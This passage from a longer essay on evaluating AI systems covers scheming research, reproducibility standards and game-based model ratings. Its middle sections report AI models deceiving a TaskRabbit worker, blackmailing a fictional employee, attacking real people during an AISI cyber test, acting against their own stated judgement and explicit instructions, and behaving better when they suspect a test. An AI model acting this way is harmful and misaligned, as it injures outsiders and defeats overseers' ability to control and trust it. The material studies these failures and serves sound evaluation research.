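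The argument has limits. If the precaution is disruptive, such as withdrawing a model that millions of people use, how often the behavior occurs matters much more, and acting on a misleading case could also do harm. The case also has to be genuine. Most importantly, the size of a possible harm is a reason to act sooner, but it doesn't make the harm more likely. One alarming result may lead someone to disconnect a system, but it doesn't show that the system is usually dangerous.

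### The lesson of ape language

Striking stories about dangerous behaviour can mislead as easily as those about ability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

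The best-known ape taught sign language was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs from Allen and Beatrix Gardner. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for it, or she may have been pointing out some water and then a bird. A single example can't show which she meant, particularly if researchers record only the impressive combinations.

The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, and documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. After Terrace published this in 1979, funding for ape language research collapsed.

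Summerfield and colleagues found similar problems in research on scheming. In one famous case, GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker by claiming to be blind, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website because the model could not. In another study, models gave wrong answers on purpose, but the researchers had told them to, so the result might show only that models follow instructions. In a third, a model blackmailed a fictional employee in a scenario that ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this result shows that models can produce harmful behaviour, but does not show how often they would do so in less contrived situations.

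The advice to count how often a behaviour occurs and to include control conditions (otherwise identical tests without the suspected cause) is clearly right for claims about a system's tendencies. It is less important for refuting a claim that a model always obeys its rules, because one genuine violation is enough, just as one polynomial rule refuted the Jacobian conjecture. Some demonstrations of ability are also hard to explain as luck. A long series of steps that all serve the same purpose probably isn't a coincidence, although two signs in a row could easily be one.

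Summerfield and colleagues discuss two further replies. The first is that anecdotes are a reasonable way to look for worst cases. They agree that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but compare relying on them to judging a tennis player by one bad call. A player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls can show which. The second reply is that apes were not improving, whereas AI models change every few months. They grant that the comparison with apes fails here and that researchers may sometimes need to publish before running every control, but they still think the field has favoured speed too much.

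Summerfield and colleagues also reject the idea that a catastrophic risk justifies accepting weaker evidence, because it invites groupthink and confirmation bias. That is a good reason not to believe a claim just because its consequences would be terrible, but it is not a reason to forgo a precaution that takes little effort while someone investigates. Calls for rigour don't conflict with open-world evaluations either. Magda Dubois and Cozmin Ududec, of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), co-wrote both Summerfield and colleagues' critique and Kapoor and colleagues' defence of small samples.

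### Turning an incident into a measurement

In July 2026, a year after that critique, AISI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had internet access and lacked some of the usual safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* states that it ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, without waiting to find out how common the behaviour was.

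Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 with that model (21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent). In the most serious run, Mythos 5 targeted a person who had nothing to do with the test, while describing that person as a simulated part of it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Nobody had designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so the objection to contrived scenarios is much weaker here. But the record could not show whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake.

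Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, a model works partly from summaries of what it has done so far. The AISI researchers took a summary from just before a key moment, added that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue. Separately, they asked it directly whether the action was allowed and whether it would harm anyone.

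After an average of about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the action was outside the limits of the test and would harm a real person. Yet it took the action in every replay the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Missing information therefore cannot fully explain what happened. Six of the seven models in this comparison often acted against their own answers, although for some this depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

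The replays started from one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was more general. They counted how often each model went as far as the final step of an attack on an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
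| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The incident was therefore not a fluke or limited to one model. But these percentages do not estimate how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. Every scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge, which gave the model a reason to try something else. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra also wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently when the results are real.

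The low figures need similar care. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, which may be why they behaved better. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than the harm to outsiders, so its score of zero might not hold where an attack is easier. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has recognised that it is in one.

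Developers can also search existing records for similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which Anthropic ran after Claude models broke into real systems during other tests. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. A meaningful incident rate would count only the runs in which the model had the opportunity to break in, rather than all 481 million. Only about 2 percent of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and a model without access could not have broken into anything outside the test.

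## What reproducibility standards require and what they miss

Anthropic could search its transcripts for break-ins because it had kept them. Outsiders who want to check a published result depend on what its authors kept and chose to release. Reporting standards, which are usually checklists, set out what authors should supply. Each item guards against a different error:

| What authors supply | Error it can expose | A case where it mattered |
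|---|---|---|
| Code | The program did not do what the paper describes | Google's chip-placement program |
| Data | The data are unsuitable, or the comparison is unfair | GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam |
| Exact model version and test date | Readers apply the result to a different model | The two versions of o3 |
| Settings and harness | Readers credit or blame the model for an effect of the set-up | The two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 |
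| Number of runs | One lucky run passes for a typical one | Samuel's win over Nealey |
| Uncertainty | Luck passes for a real difference, or an unclear result for a tie | Claudico's "statistical tie" |
| Failed and discarded runs | The best of many tries passes for the only one | Private testing on Chatbot Arena |

The last item is the hardest to enforce, because readers of a paper usually can't tell how many runs its authors left out.

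### How much a random seed can change

The number of runs became a serious concern in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. A number called the random seed determines the many random choices made during training, including the network's starting values. Two runs with the same code and settings but different seeds can therefore produce programs of very different quality.

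In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used TRPO, a popular training method, to teach a simulated two-legged creature called HalfCheetah to run. They trained it ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016). Someone who had labelled one group "old method" and the other "new method" could have reported a significant improvement.

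Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some divisions will show a larger difference between the groups than others. The experiment therefore shows that averages of five runs can mislead badly, but not how often they do. Five was still a high number of runs for the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer, and that some papers averaged only the best runs.

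Differences in code and settings could matter even more. Henderson and colleagues tested three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same size of network, and the average scores over five runs were 1,939, 834 and 205. When they used another method, PPO, on a simulated one-legged hopper, enlarging one network cut the average score from 2,790 to 61, though the larger network may have needed different settings. A researcher who tunes a new method carefully but leaves the older one at poor settings can therefore produce a large lead even if the new method is no better. Stockfish's settings in 2017 had a milder effect of the same kind.

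Henderson and colleagues did not recommend a fixed number of runs, since the right number depends on how much the results vary. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic rule: "A single lucky seed is not evidence." According to the book, other people should be able to trace what the researchers did, the researchers should measure how much the results vary, and the conclusion should not depend on one hidden seed. The book does not require every rerun to match the original bit for bit, which is often impractical on graphics processors.

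### The NeurIPS programme

Joelle Pineau, who worked on the seed experiment, also worked with other researchers to improve reporting at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2019 the conference introduced a policy encouraging authors to release code, a checklist to complete when submitting a paper, and a challenge inviting other researchers to reproduce the results.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reported that about 40 percent of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, and that at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5 percent of those papers. Some reviewers may have overlooked the code, but the gap suggests that a ticked box is not very reliable evidence unless someone checks it.

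Reviewers reported 5,298 times that code was available. They looked at it in 43 percent of those cases (2,255) and found it useful in 25 percent (1,315). In 3,881 cases where there was no code, they wished there had been. Papers with code also received higher scores, but this doesn't show that the code raised their scores, since careful authors may be more likely both to write good papers and to release code.

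The share of papers with code was rising at the time, although the policy did not require authors to release it. Some researchers had objected that companies could not release proprietary software, but most industry papers had code by the final deadline. These figures measure how much authors shared, which is easier to count than the number of false results the programme prevented.

Better reporting would probably make more results reproducible. Pineau and colleagues cite a study of 255 papers by Edward Raff, who found that 63.5 percent of the results could be reproduced. The rate was 85 percent when the original authors helped and 4 percent when they did not reply. Missing information may therefore explain many of the failures. But authors who knew their results were sound may also have been more willing to help, and Pineau and colleagues left open how much of the problem was poor reporting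 and how much was unsound results.

### A standard for matches against people

Checklists for machine learning papers were not written with staged matches in mind. Volz and Naujoks proposed a standard for game-playing programs that covers three subjects:

- The problem: the task, how the game measures success, what information and actions the program has, and any limits such as a maximum reaction time.
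- The program: its hardware, how much computing it used in training and during play, how complicated it is, and what human knowledge its developers built in.
- The measurement: the opponents, the number of trials, how much the test conditions varied, and how the researchers combined the results.

Under this standard, DeepMind would have had to describe AlphaStar's view of the whole map alongside the 10–0 score. IBM would have had to disclose that its team programmed the knight sacrifice into Deep Blue on the morning of the deciding game. Readers would then have known much more about what each result meant.

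Volz and Naujoks offered the standard as a starting point and had not yet applied it to a range of games. They also warned against making benchmark scores the only basis for accepting papers, because researchers would then fit their methods to the benchmark.

### Official guidance

Government bodies have started to publish guidance on testing AI, most of it in draft and voluntary. In the United States, much of it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces an initial draft of guidance called AI 800-2, which is meant to make tests of language models more valid, transparent and reproducible. The agency took comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. In one comment, *NIST benchmark reliability*, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy, or how often a model succeeds on average,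 is necessary but not sufficient, and that evaluators should also treat reliability, or whether it succeeds every time, as an objective.

NIST published more technical advice on error bars in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model instead of only averaging right and wrong answers. An evaluator can then see how much of the variation in the results comes from the questions. The researchers applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks, and NIST reports that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But a precise estimate can still be wrong. If a harness erases a model's memory after every move, asking more questions will only measure the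 handicapped model more precisely.

NIST (2026) released another draft, AI 200-2, in August. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft describes a four-stage method for organisations to design tests suited to their own purposes, and covers systems from simple statistical models to agents.

NIST is also launching its own tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme, due to start in summer 2026, that tests models on blind data, which makes it harder to prepare them for the questions. NIST warned against drawing strong conclusions from the early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

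International guidance has similar gaps. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves agent testing largely to other guidance, because testing agents raises further questions about harnesses and reliability. The mistakes that follow a striking demonstration are often in how people interpret it, so an evaluator could follow this document closely and still publish a misleading headline.

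### Frontier Lag

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, posted May 2026, revised September 2026) measures how well academic papers report tests of language models. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an index of research, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 records they found, 18,574 tested a named language model on a practical task and gave a numerical result. Medicine was the most common subject, and others included law, education, coding and scientific reasoning. A language model sorted the papers and extracted the details, and two people labelled a sample to check its work.

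To measure how outdated the tested models were, Gringras and Salahshoor used an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score, with GPT-5 at 150. They compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one available at the time of testing. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year, and only 17 percent of papers tested the leading model of the time. In papers from the first quarter of 2026, the most commonly tested model was still GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

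The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4 percent of the papers with readable full text gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication for the rest. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. In the 746 scored papers with a known date, it was 3.52. The gap at the time of testing may therefore have been much smaller than the headline figure. It is larger by the time a paper reaches readers, because models keep improving during review. With no assumed delay, which roughly measures the gap on publication day, the median was 14.84 points.

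Gringras and Salahshoor also found 4,014 papers that tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available, with a median difference of 12.63 points between the two. This figure is fragile too, because in 2,588 of the papers the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which only just met the rule that both models be released within 90 days of each other. Moving GPT-4's release by one day, to match OpenAI's date, lowered the median to 8.54 points.

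The evidence on missing settings is stronger, because it requires no guess about dates. The auditors could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers:

- Of 524 papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2 percent stated whether this feature was on. In abstracts the rate was 2.2 percent.
- Of the papers on models that can use tools, such as web search, 5.6 percent stated whether the model had them.
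- Most papers, 71.9 percent, described how the researchers had prompted the model.
- Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2 percent, reported every setting that applied.

An estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general rather than about the model the researchers tested. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail" at a diagnosis may have no way to know that the test used a small, old model without tools.

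The audit does not show how much these choices understate what AI can do, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests with better models or settings. They offer an illustration from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. It starts with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 80.8 percent of the problems, and applies nine downgrades, such as an older model, less reasoning and no tools, to reach 9.9 percent. Only three of the nine steps use direct measurements on that test, and each of those also changes the model. The other six are estimates, and the calculation assumes that the downgrades act independently, so the 9.9 percent is hypothetical and does not measure typical practice. Still, settings alone can have large effects. Changing two of them nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

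Testing an old model mainly makes negative conclusions unreliable. If GPT-4o could do a task, newer models probably can as well, so a reported success usually stays true, but a reported failure may not. The audit did not find that papers with negative conclusions tested older models. They were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive conclusions, and the confidence interval included zero, so both groups were about equally out of date.

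Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model version, the level of AI ability the paper claims to describe, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting them would take about two sentences, a small burden for the confusion it could prevent. But a checklist may work best for the items that are easiest to satisfy. In a review they cite of 159 medical papers in leading journals, 96.9 percent named the model version, but only 49.1 percent gave the exact prompt and 15.1 percent dealt with randomness in the answers. Gringras and Salahshoor's own audit isn't fully open either, since they published the software and the plan but supply the underlying data only on request.

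### Grading evidence about loss of control

Complete reporting lets readers see how narrow a test was, but they still have to judge how much a narrow test is worth. In their October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues try to make this judgment systematically for loss of control, a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. They graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and made 25 assessments in all because some studies covered several properties.

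Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold elsewhere. Each time they chose between "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". To be graded reasonable on the last question, called external validity, a study has to do well in four main respects:

- Model diversity: it tests several families, sizes or versions of model.
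- Realism: its conditions resemble those in which people would use the system.
- Elicitation: its prompts reveal the behaviour without creating or suppressing it, and the researchers try more than one.
- Robustness checks: the result survives changes to the set-up, and the researchers did not pick out the best examples.

The scale gives "single model, single scenario" as an example of insufficient evidence, and one insufficient grade makes the whole study "speculative", regardless of its other grades. In the most serious run in AISI's cybersecurity incident, Mythos 5 targeted a real person. That run was as realistic as possible, but on its own it would count as speculative because it involved one model in one situation. AISI's follow-up used eight models and 100 scenarios, and would probably earn at least the middle grade. It might not earn the top grade, because the scenarios were simulated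 and some models often noticed this.

The published grades fit this pattern. The raters gave external validity the middle grade in 24 of the 25 assessments and judged it insufficient in the other. They gave the middle grade to a 2025 Anthropic study of blackmail and similar behaviour in 16 models, objecting that its scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to keep its goal. Uuk and colleagues concluded that six of the eight properties were "weakly plausible", which they mean as a description of the evidence, not an estimate of how likely each property is.

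The scale does little to separate better studies from worse ones, since the raters agreed unanimously on only 60 percent of grades and nearly four-fifths of their ratings were "proceed with caution". As Uuk and colleagues acknowledge, it also puts a striking result from an artificial test in the same category as a study that found nothing. That grouping is reasonable for a claim about how AI systems generally behave, but too harsh for an existence claim. The top grade may also be out of reach for studies of the most dangerous abilities, because a fully realistic test might be irresponsible to run.

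The delay that Gringras and Salahshoor measured also affects the review. It covers studies found up to August 2025, and the models in those studies are now more than a year old. Its one negative verdict was "weakly implausible", for situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. By the time the review appeared, newer models often suspected that AISI's simulated scenarios were not real.

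### What a complete report can still miss

Even a paper that satisfies every item on a checklist may be impossible to reproduce. If a company has withdrawn the model, nobody outside the company can run it, even if the paper gives the exact version number. Other tests cost too much to repeat. Some researchers raised this objection to the NeurIPS policy, and Pineau and colleagues replied that others had reproduced both AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months of their release. But those were famous systems that many groups wanted to rebuild. Few people would pay to repeat Anthropic's compiler experiment just to check the result.

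A result can also be reproducible and wrong. If the code contains a mistake, anyone who runs it will get the same wrong answer, which is why Pineau and colleagues see value in writing a new program from the paper's description. A reproducible result may also rest on an unsuitable comparison, as GPT-4's bar exam percentile did, or on an unsuitable test. Uuk and colleagues point out that a model may seem to know it is being evaluated when it has only memorised public test questions. Checklists also rely on the data being trustworthy, and the data in the MIT materials paper was not.

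The largest gap is that these rules mostly apply to academic papers. The NeurIPS policy expected code only from accepted papers, and Gringras and Salahshoor want journals, reviewers and funders to enforce their checklist. These rules don't cover videos, posts on X or launch events. Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems did not have to pass a reviewer, who might have asked what "open" meant. AI companies have also become less transparent, with their average score on a transparency index recently falling from 58 to 40, according to Gringras and Salahshoor.

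### Logs when nobody can repeat the test

People can examine a test they cannot repeat if the researchers publish its logs, which record the prompts, the system's actions and the results. A checklist for software engineering research that Gringras and Salahshoor describe already includes prompts and logs. Readers can see from the logs how much people helped, whether the grading was fair, and whether the system reached its result in an acceptable way. For example, the logs that Kapoor and colleagues kept showed the invented phone number on Apple's form.

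Logs cannot show what the system would have done with other prompts or against another opponent. A developer can also release the log of one success and keep the failures private. The best remedy for this selective release is to publish the logs of every run, or at least to state how many runs there were.

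## How sustained head-to-head comparison works

Games between programs, unlike many tests, are easy to repeat, and two chess programs can play each other thousands of times. Organisers can therefore replace a single staged match with a measurement that continues for years. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the rules, including the time limit, the harness and the penalty for an illegal move.
2. Pair every entrant with every other. This format is a round robin, unlike a knockout, in which the loser of a match plays no more.
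3. Balance the sides, so that each entrant plays White as often as Black, or holds the cards that its opponent held.
4. Record every result, including crashes and forfeits.
5. Fit a rating to each entrant and calculate an interval around it.
6. Admit new entrants, play more games and fit the ratings again.

OpenAI Five's public matches gave a precise win rate, but its opponents did not also play each other under the same rules, so nobody could rate them and the program on one scale.

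### From results to ratings

Many such comparisons use Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system for human chess players. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, then A's expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A player's expected score is 50 percent against an equally rated opponent, 64 percent with a 100-point rating lead and 91 percent with a 400-point lead. After each game, the rating system adds K × (actual score − expected score) to the player's rating, where K is a constant such as 20. A player with a 100-point lead therefore gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a defeat.

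Updating after every game makes sense for people, who improve and decline. A program that stays the same has one strength throughout, so it is better to fit all its results at once. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every entrant a positive strength, and A beats B with this probability:

strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

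This is the Elo formula in another form, because a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. With those strengths, each entrant's expected total score equals its actual total.

Suppose program A wins 20 of 30 games against B, and B wins 20 of 30 against C. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both two-thirds. Setting C's rating at zero gives B a rating of 120 and A a rating of 241. The model predicts that A would score 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, against C, although the two have never played each other.

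Now suppose A and C do meet, and each wins 15 of 30 games. No set of ratings fits all three results. The best compromise rates A at 78, B at 39 and C at zero. With those ratings, A should score 16.7 points against B and 18.3 against C, but it scored 20 and 15. The ratings give the right total for A, 35 points, but the wrong score against each opponent.

Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 500 to all three would change no prediction. These differences are also uncertain. Based only on A's 30 games against B, the 95 percent interval for A's lead runs from about zero to 280 points. When there are many entrants, analysts often calculate intervals by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of results at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and fit the ratings again. They repeat this about a thousand times, then take the range containing the middle 95 percent of each entrant's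 ratings.

### Computer chess

Chess programmers have the longest experience of sustained head-to-head comparison. The Swedish Chess Computer Association began publishing a rating list in 1984, and other volunteers now maintain the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL). They run programs against each other at standard time limits and recalculate the ratings as new versions appear. Old versions can stay in the comparison because anyone with a copy can still run them.

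The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is the best-known public contest between chess programs. Programs qualify through a series of leagues, and the top two play a 100-game final. The organisers choose 50 openings, and each program plays both sides of every one, so if an opening favours White, both programs get the benefit once.

Even 100 games often fail to separate the leading programs. Stockfish met Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in four finals between early 2019 and July 2020:

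| Season | Stockfish | Leela | Stockfish wins | Draws | Leela wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 50½ | 49½ | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 15 | 46½ | 53½ | 7 | 79 | 14 |
| 17 | 47½ | 52½ | 12 | 71 | 17 |
| 18 | 53½ | 46½ | 23 | 61 | 16 |

Each program won two finals, and over the 400 games Leela led by 202 points to 198. If the games were independent, the 95 percent interval for each final would include an even score. The paired openings probably make the true intervals somewhat narrower. The programs also changed between seasons, so the later results are not a replication of the earlier ones. A final like this decides the title, but it is weak evidence about which of two closely matched programs is better.

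Stockfish's developers need to detect much smaller differences, because they improve the program through many tiny changes. Their testing system, Fishtest, runs games between the old and new versions on volunteers' computers. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which ends testing as soon as the evidence for or against the change is strong enough, rather than after a fixed number of games.

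The test compares two hypotheses. Suppose the first is that the new version is no better and wins half its games, and the second is that it wins 55 percent. Assume there are no draws. The running total starts at zero. Each win adds ln(0.55/0.50), or 0.095, because a win is slightly more likely under the second hypothesis. Each loss subtracts 0.105. The tester accepts the change if the total reaches 2.94 and rejects it if the total falls to −2.94. The limit of 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps each kind of error to about 5 percent.

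With 220 wins and 180 losses, the total is about 2.0, so the test continues. With 330 wins and 270 losses, it is just over 3.0, so the test has stopped by then. For a version with a true win rate of 55 percent, the test takes about 530 games on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 1,080.

Stopping early usually misleads the tester. Someone who runs an ordinary significance test after every game and stops at the first significant result will eventually conclude that one of two identical programs is better. The sequential test avoids this because its limits account for checking after every game.

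A typical first test on Fishtest checks for a gain of about two Elo points, on a scale adjusted for draws. By the same calculation, confirming a real gain of that size takes about 160,000 games on average, compared with about 330,000 in a test with a fixed number of games. A change that makes Stockfish ten points worse fails after about 16,000. The developers retest changes that pass, with more time per game. This second test matters because they try so many ideas. Of a thousand useless changes, about 50 would pass the first test by luck, but only two or three should pass both.

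### Kaggle Game Arena

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, launched Game Arena, which makes this kind of comparison by having general-purpose language models play each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's methods and reports results for models available in February 2026, which played without tools or extra training. Every model received the state of the game as text through the same harness.

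In chess, each pair of the 11 models played 40 games, 20 with each colour, for a total of 2,200 games. The harness gave the models the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. A model that proposed an illegal move got three more tries, with no explanation of what was wrong, and lost the game if all three failed.

In poker, each pair of the ten models played 20,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, for a total of 900,000. The organisers used duplicate play, in sequences of 100 hands. They also showed both players' hidden cards after every hand so that the models could learn each other's habits faster. Ordinary poker players never get this much information, so the results apply to a slightly unusual game.

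Werewolf is a game of persuasion for eight players. Two are secretly werewolves, who eliminate the others at night, and by day everyone argues and votes on whom to expel. The two sides cannot be made identical, so the organisers adjusted the rules. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight roles in tests, the villagers won 73 percent of games under the standard rules and 57 percent after changes such as rotating the order of speaking and voting. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues then used 31,472 games to estimate each model's skill in each role, so that a model would not gain from playing as a villager more often.

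The table gives the results. Poker scores are in big blinds won per 100 hands, and a dash means the model did not take part.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker | Werewolf rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 | 2 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8 |
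| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

The chess ratings have margins of error of about 100 points, which is much less than the gap of almost 300 between Gemini 3 Flash and o3 but much more than the 28 points between the two Gemini models. A 28-point lead means an expected score of 54 percent, and confirming it would take about 1,200 games if there were no draws. In a second version of the test, which started games from 20 popular openings, Flash finished ten points ahead of Pro. The rest of the order stayed the same, so the models' ranks did not depend much on their usual opening, the Sicilian Defence.

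A chess rating here partly measures whether a model can follow the rules. The Gemini models needed to retry after an illegal move less than once every five games, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five retries in a single game, mostly in the later stages. A common mistake was ignoring a check. The weaker models might have scored better if they had been given a list of legal moves.

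Google ran the contest, and its models came first and second in two of the three games. That is a reason for caution, as it was with IBM's match against Kasparov. But Gemini 3 Pro came eighth of ten at poker, and the organisers published the harness, the prompts and the game records, so others can check the results and rerun the tests.

### The knockout events

The organisers also staged short knockout tournaments for the public, with famous players as commentators. In August 2025, eight models competed in a chess tournament. Each match lasted up to four games and the first model to 2½ points advanced, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, beating Grok 4 in the final.

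Grok looked like the favourite until the last day of the tournament. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* quotes a Chess.com writer who had thought Grok "by far the strongest chess player" until that day, when it repeatedly lost its queen. Anyone who judged the models after the semifinals would probably have picked Grok over the OpenAI model that beat it.

Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* had explained that the knockout was an exhibition using a sample of the matches, and that a round robin with over a hundred games for every pair would determine the ranking. The actual number was smaller; Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* quotes the organisers as running "40+ matches per pairing". The resulting rating estimates were 1,686 for o3 and 1,395 for Grok 4, so this time both formats ranked o3 higher.

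The round robin is much stronger evidence than the 4–0 win, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 47 percent. With a lead of 291 points, o3 should score about 84 percent against Grok and would win four games in a row only about half the time. The later paper also supports the ranking, with games that put o3 236 points ahead, for an expected score of about 80 percent.

The second knockout, in poker, ran from February 2 to 4, 2026. Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the top eight models on the poker leaderboard would compete, and that the full leaderboard would be released on the day of the final. GPT-5.2 led the round robin, with a 95 percent interval of 40 to 54 big blinds per 100 hands, and o3 came second with 22 to 38. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues base their whole analysis on the round robin and do not report who won the knockout.

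By their figures, the best player would probably not win a knockout tournament, so the winner's identity would prove little. GPT-5.2 was the only model with a winning record against every opponent, but it won only 57 to 76 percent of its matches, depending on the opponent. These matches were presumably the 100-hand sequences. If each knockout round were one such match, GPT-5.2 would win three in a row between 19 and 44 percent of the time. Longer matches would improve its chances, but each model played 180,000 hands in the round robin.

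Around the same time, The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Flash led "all rankings", which would include poker. Kelly had claimed this only for chess and Werewolf, and the two models came eighth and sixth in the published poker results. Someone probably assumed that a model that leads in two games also leads in the third, as people in the trivia experiments tended to do.

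### Different opponents, different games

Grok 4's third place at poker depended heavily on one opponent. It had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, but it won 90 percent of its matches against GPT-5 mini and took a great many chips from it. GPT-5 mini accounted for about two-thirds of all the chips lost in the round robin. The interval for Grok 4's winnings, 15 to 39 big blinds per 100 hands, is also the widest of any model's, and it overlaps with fourth-placed Claude Opus 4.5's interval of 12 to 24.

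Whether Grok 4 deserves third place depends on what the ranking is for. An annual competition for poker programs had two categories, according to Carnegie Mellon University. One ranked entrants by total winnings, and the other eliminated the entrant with the lowest total in each round, so that nobody could win just by taking chips from the weakest. Grok 4 might well have ranked lower under the second system, because GPT-5 mini would have been eliminated first.

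GPT-5 mini finished last in the overall ranking by chips, but it won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55 percent against Gemini 3 Flash. Someone who saw only those matches would have thought it a decent player. A player can win most of its matches and still lose chips overall if it loses more in its defeats than it gains in its wins.

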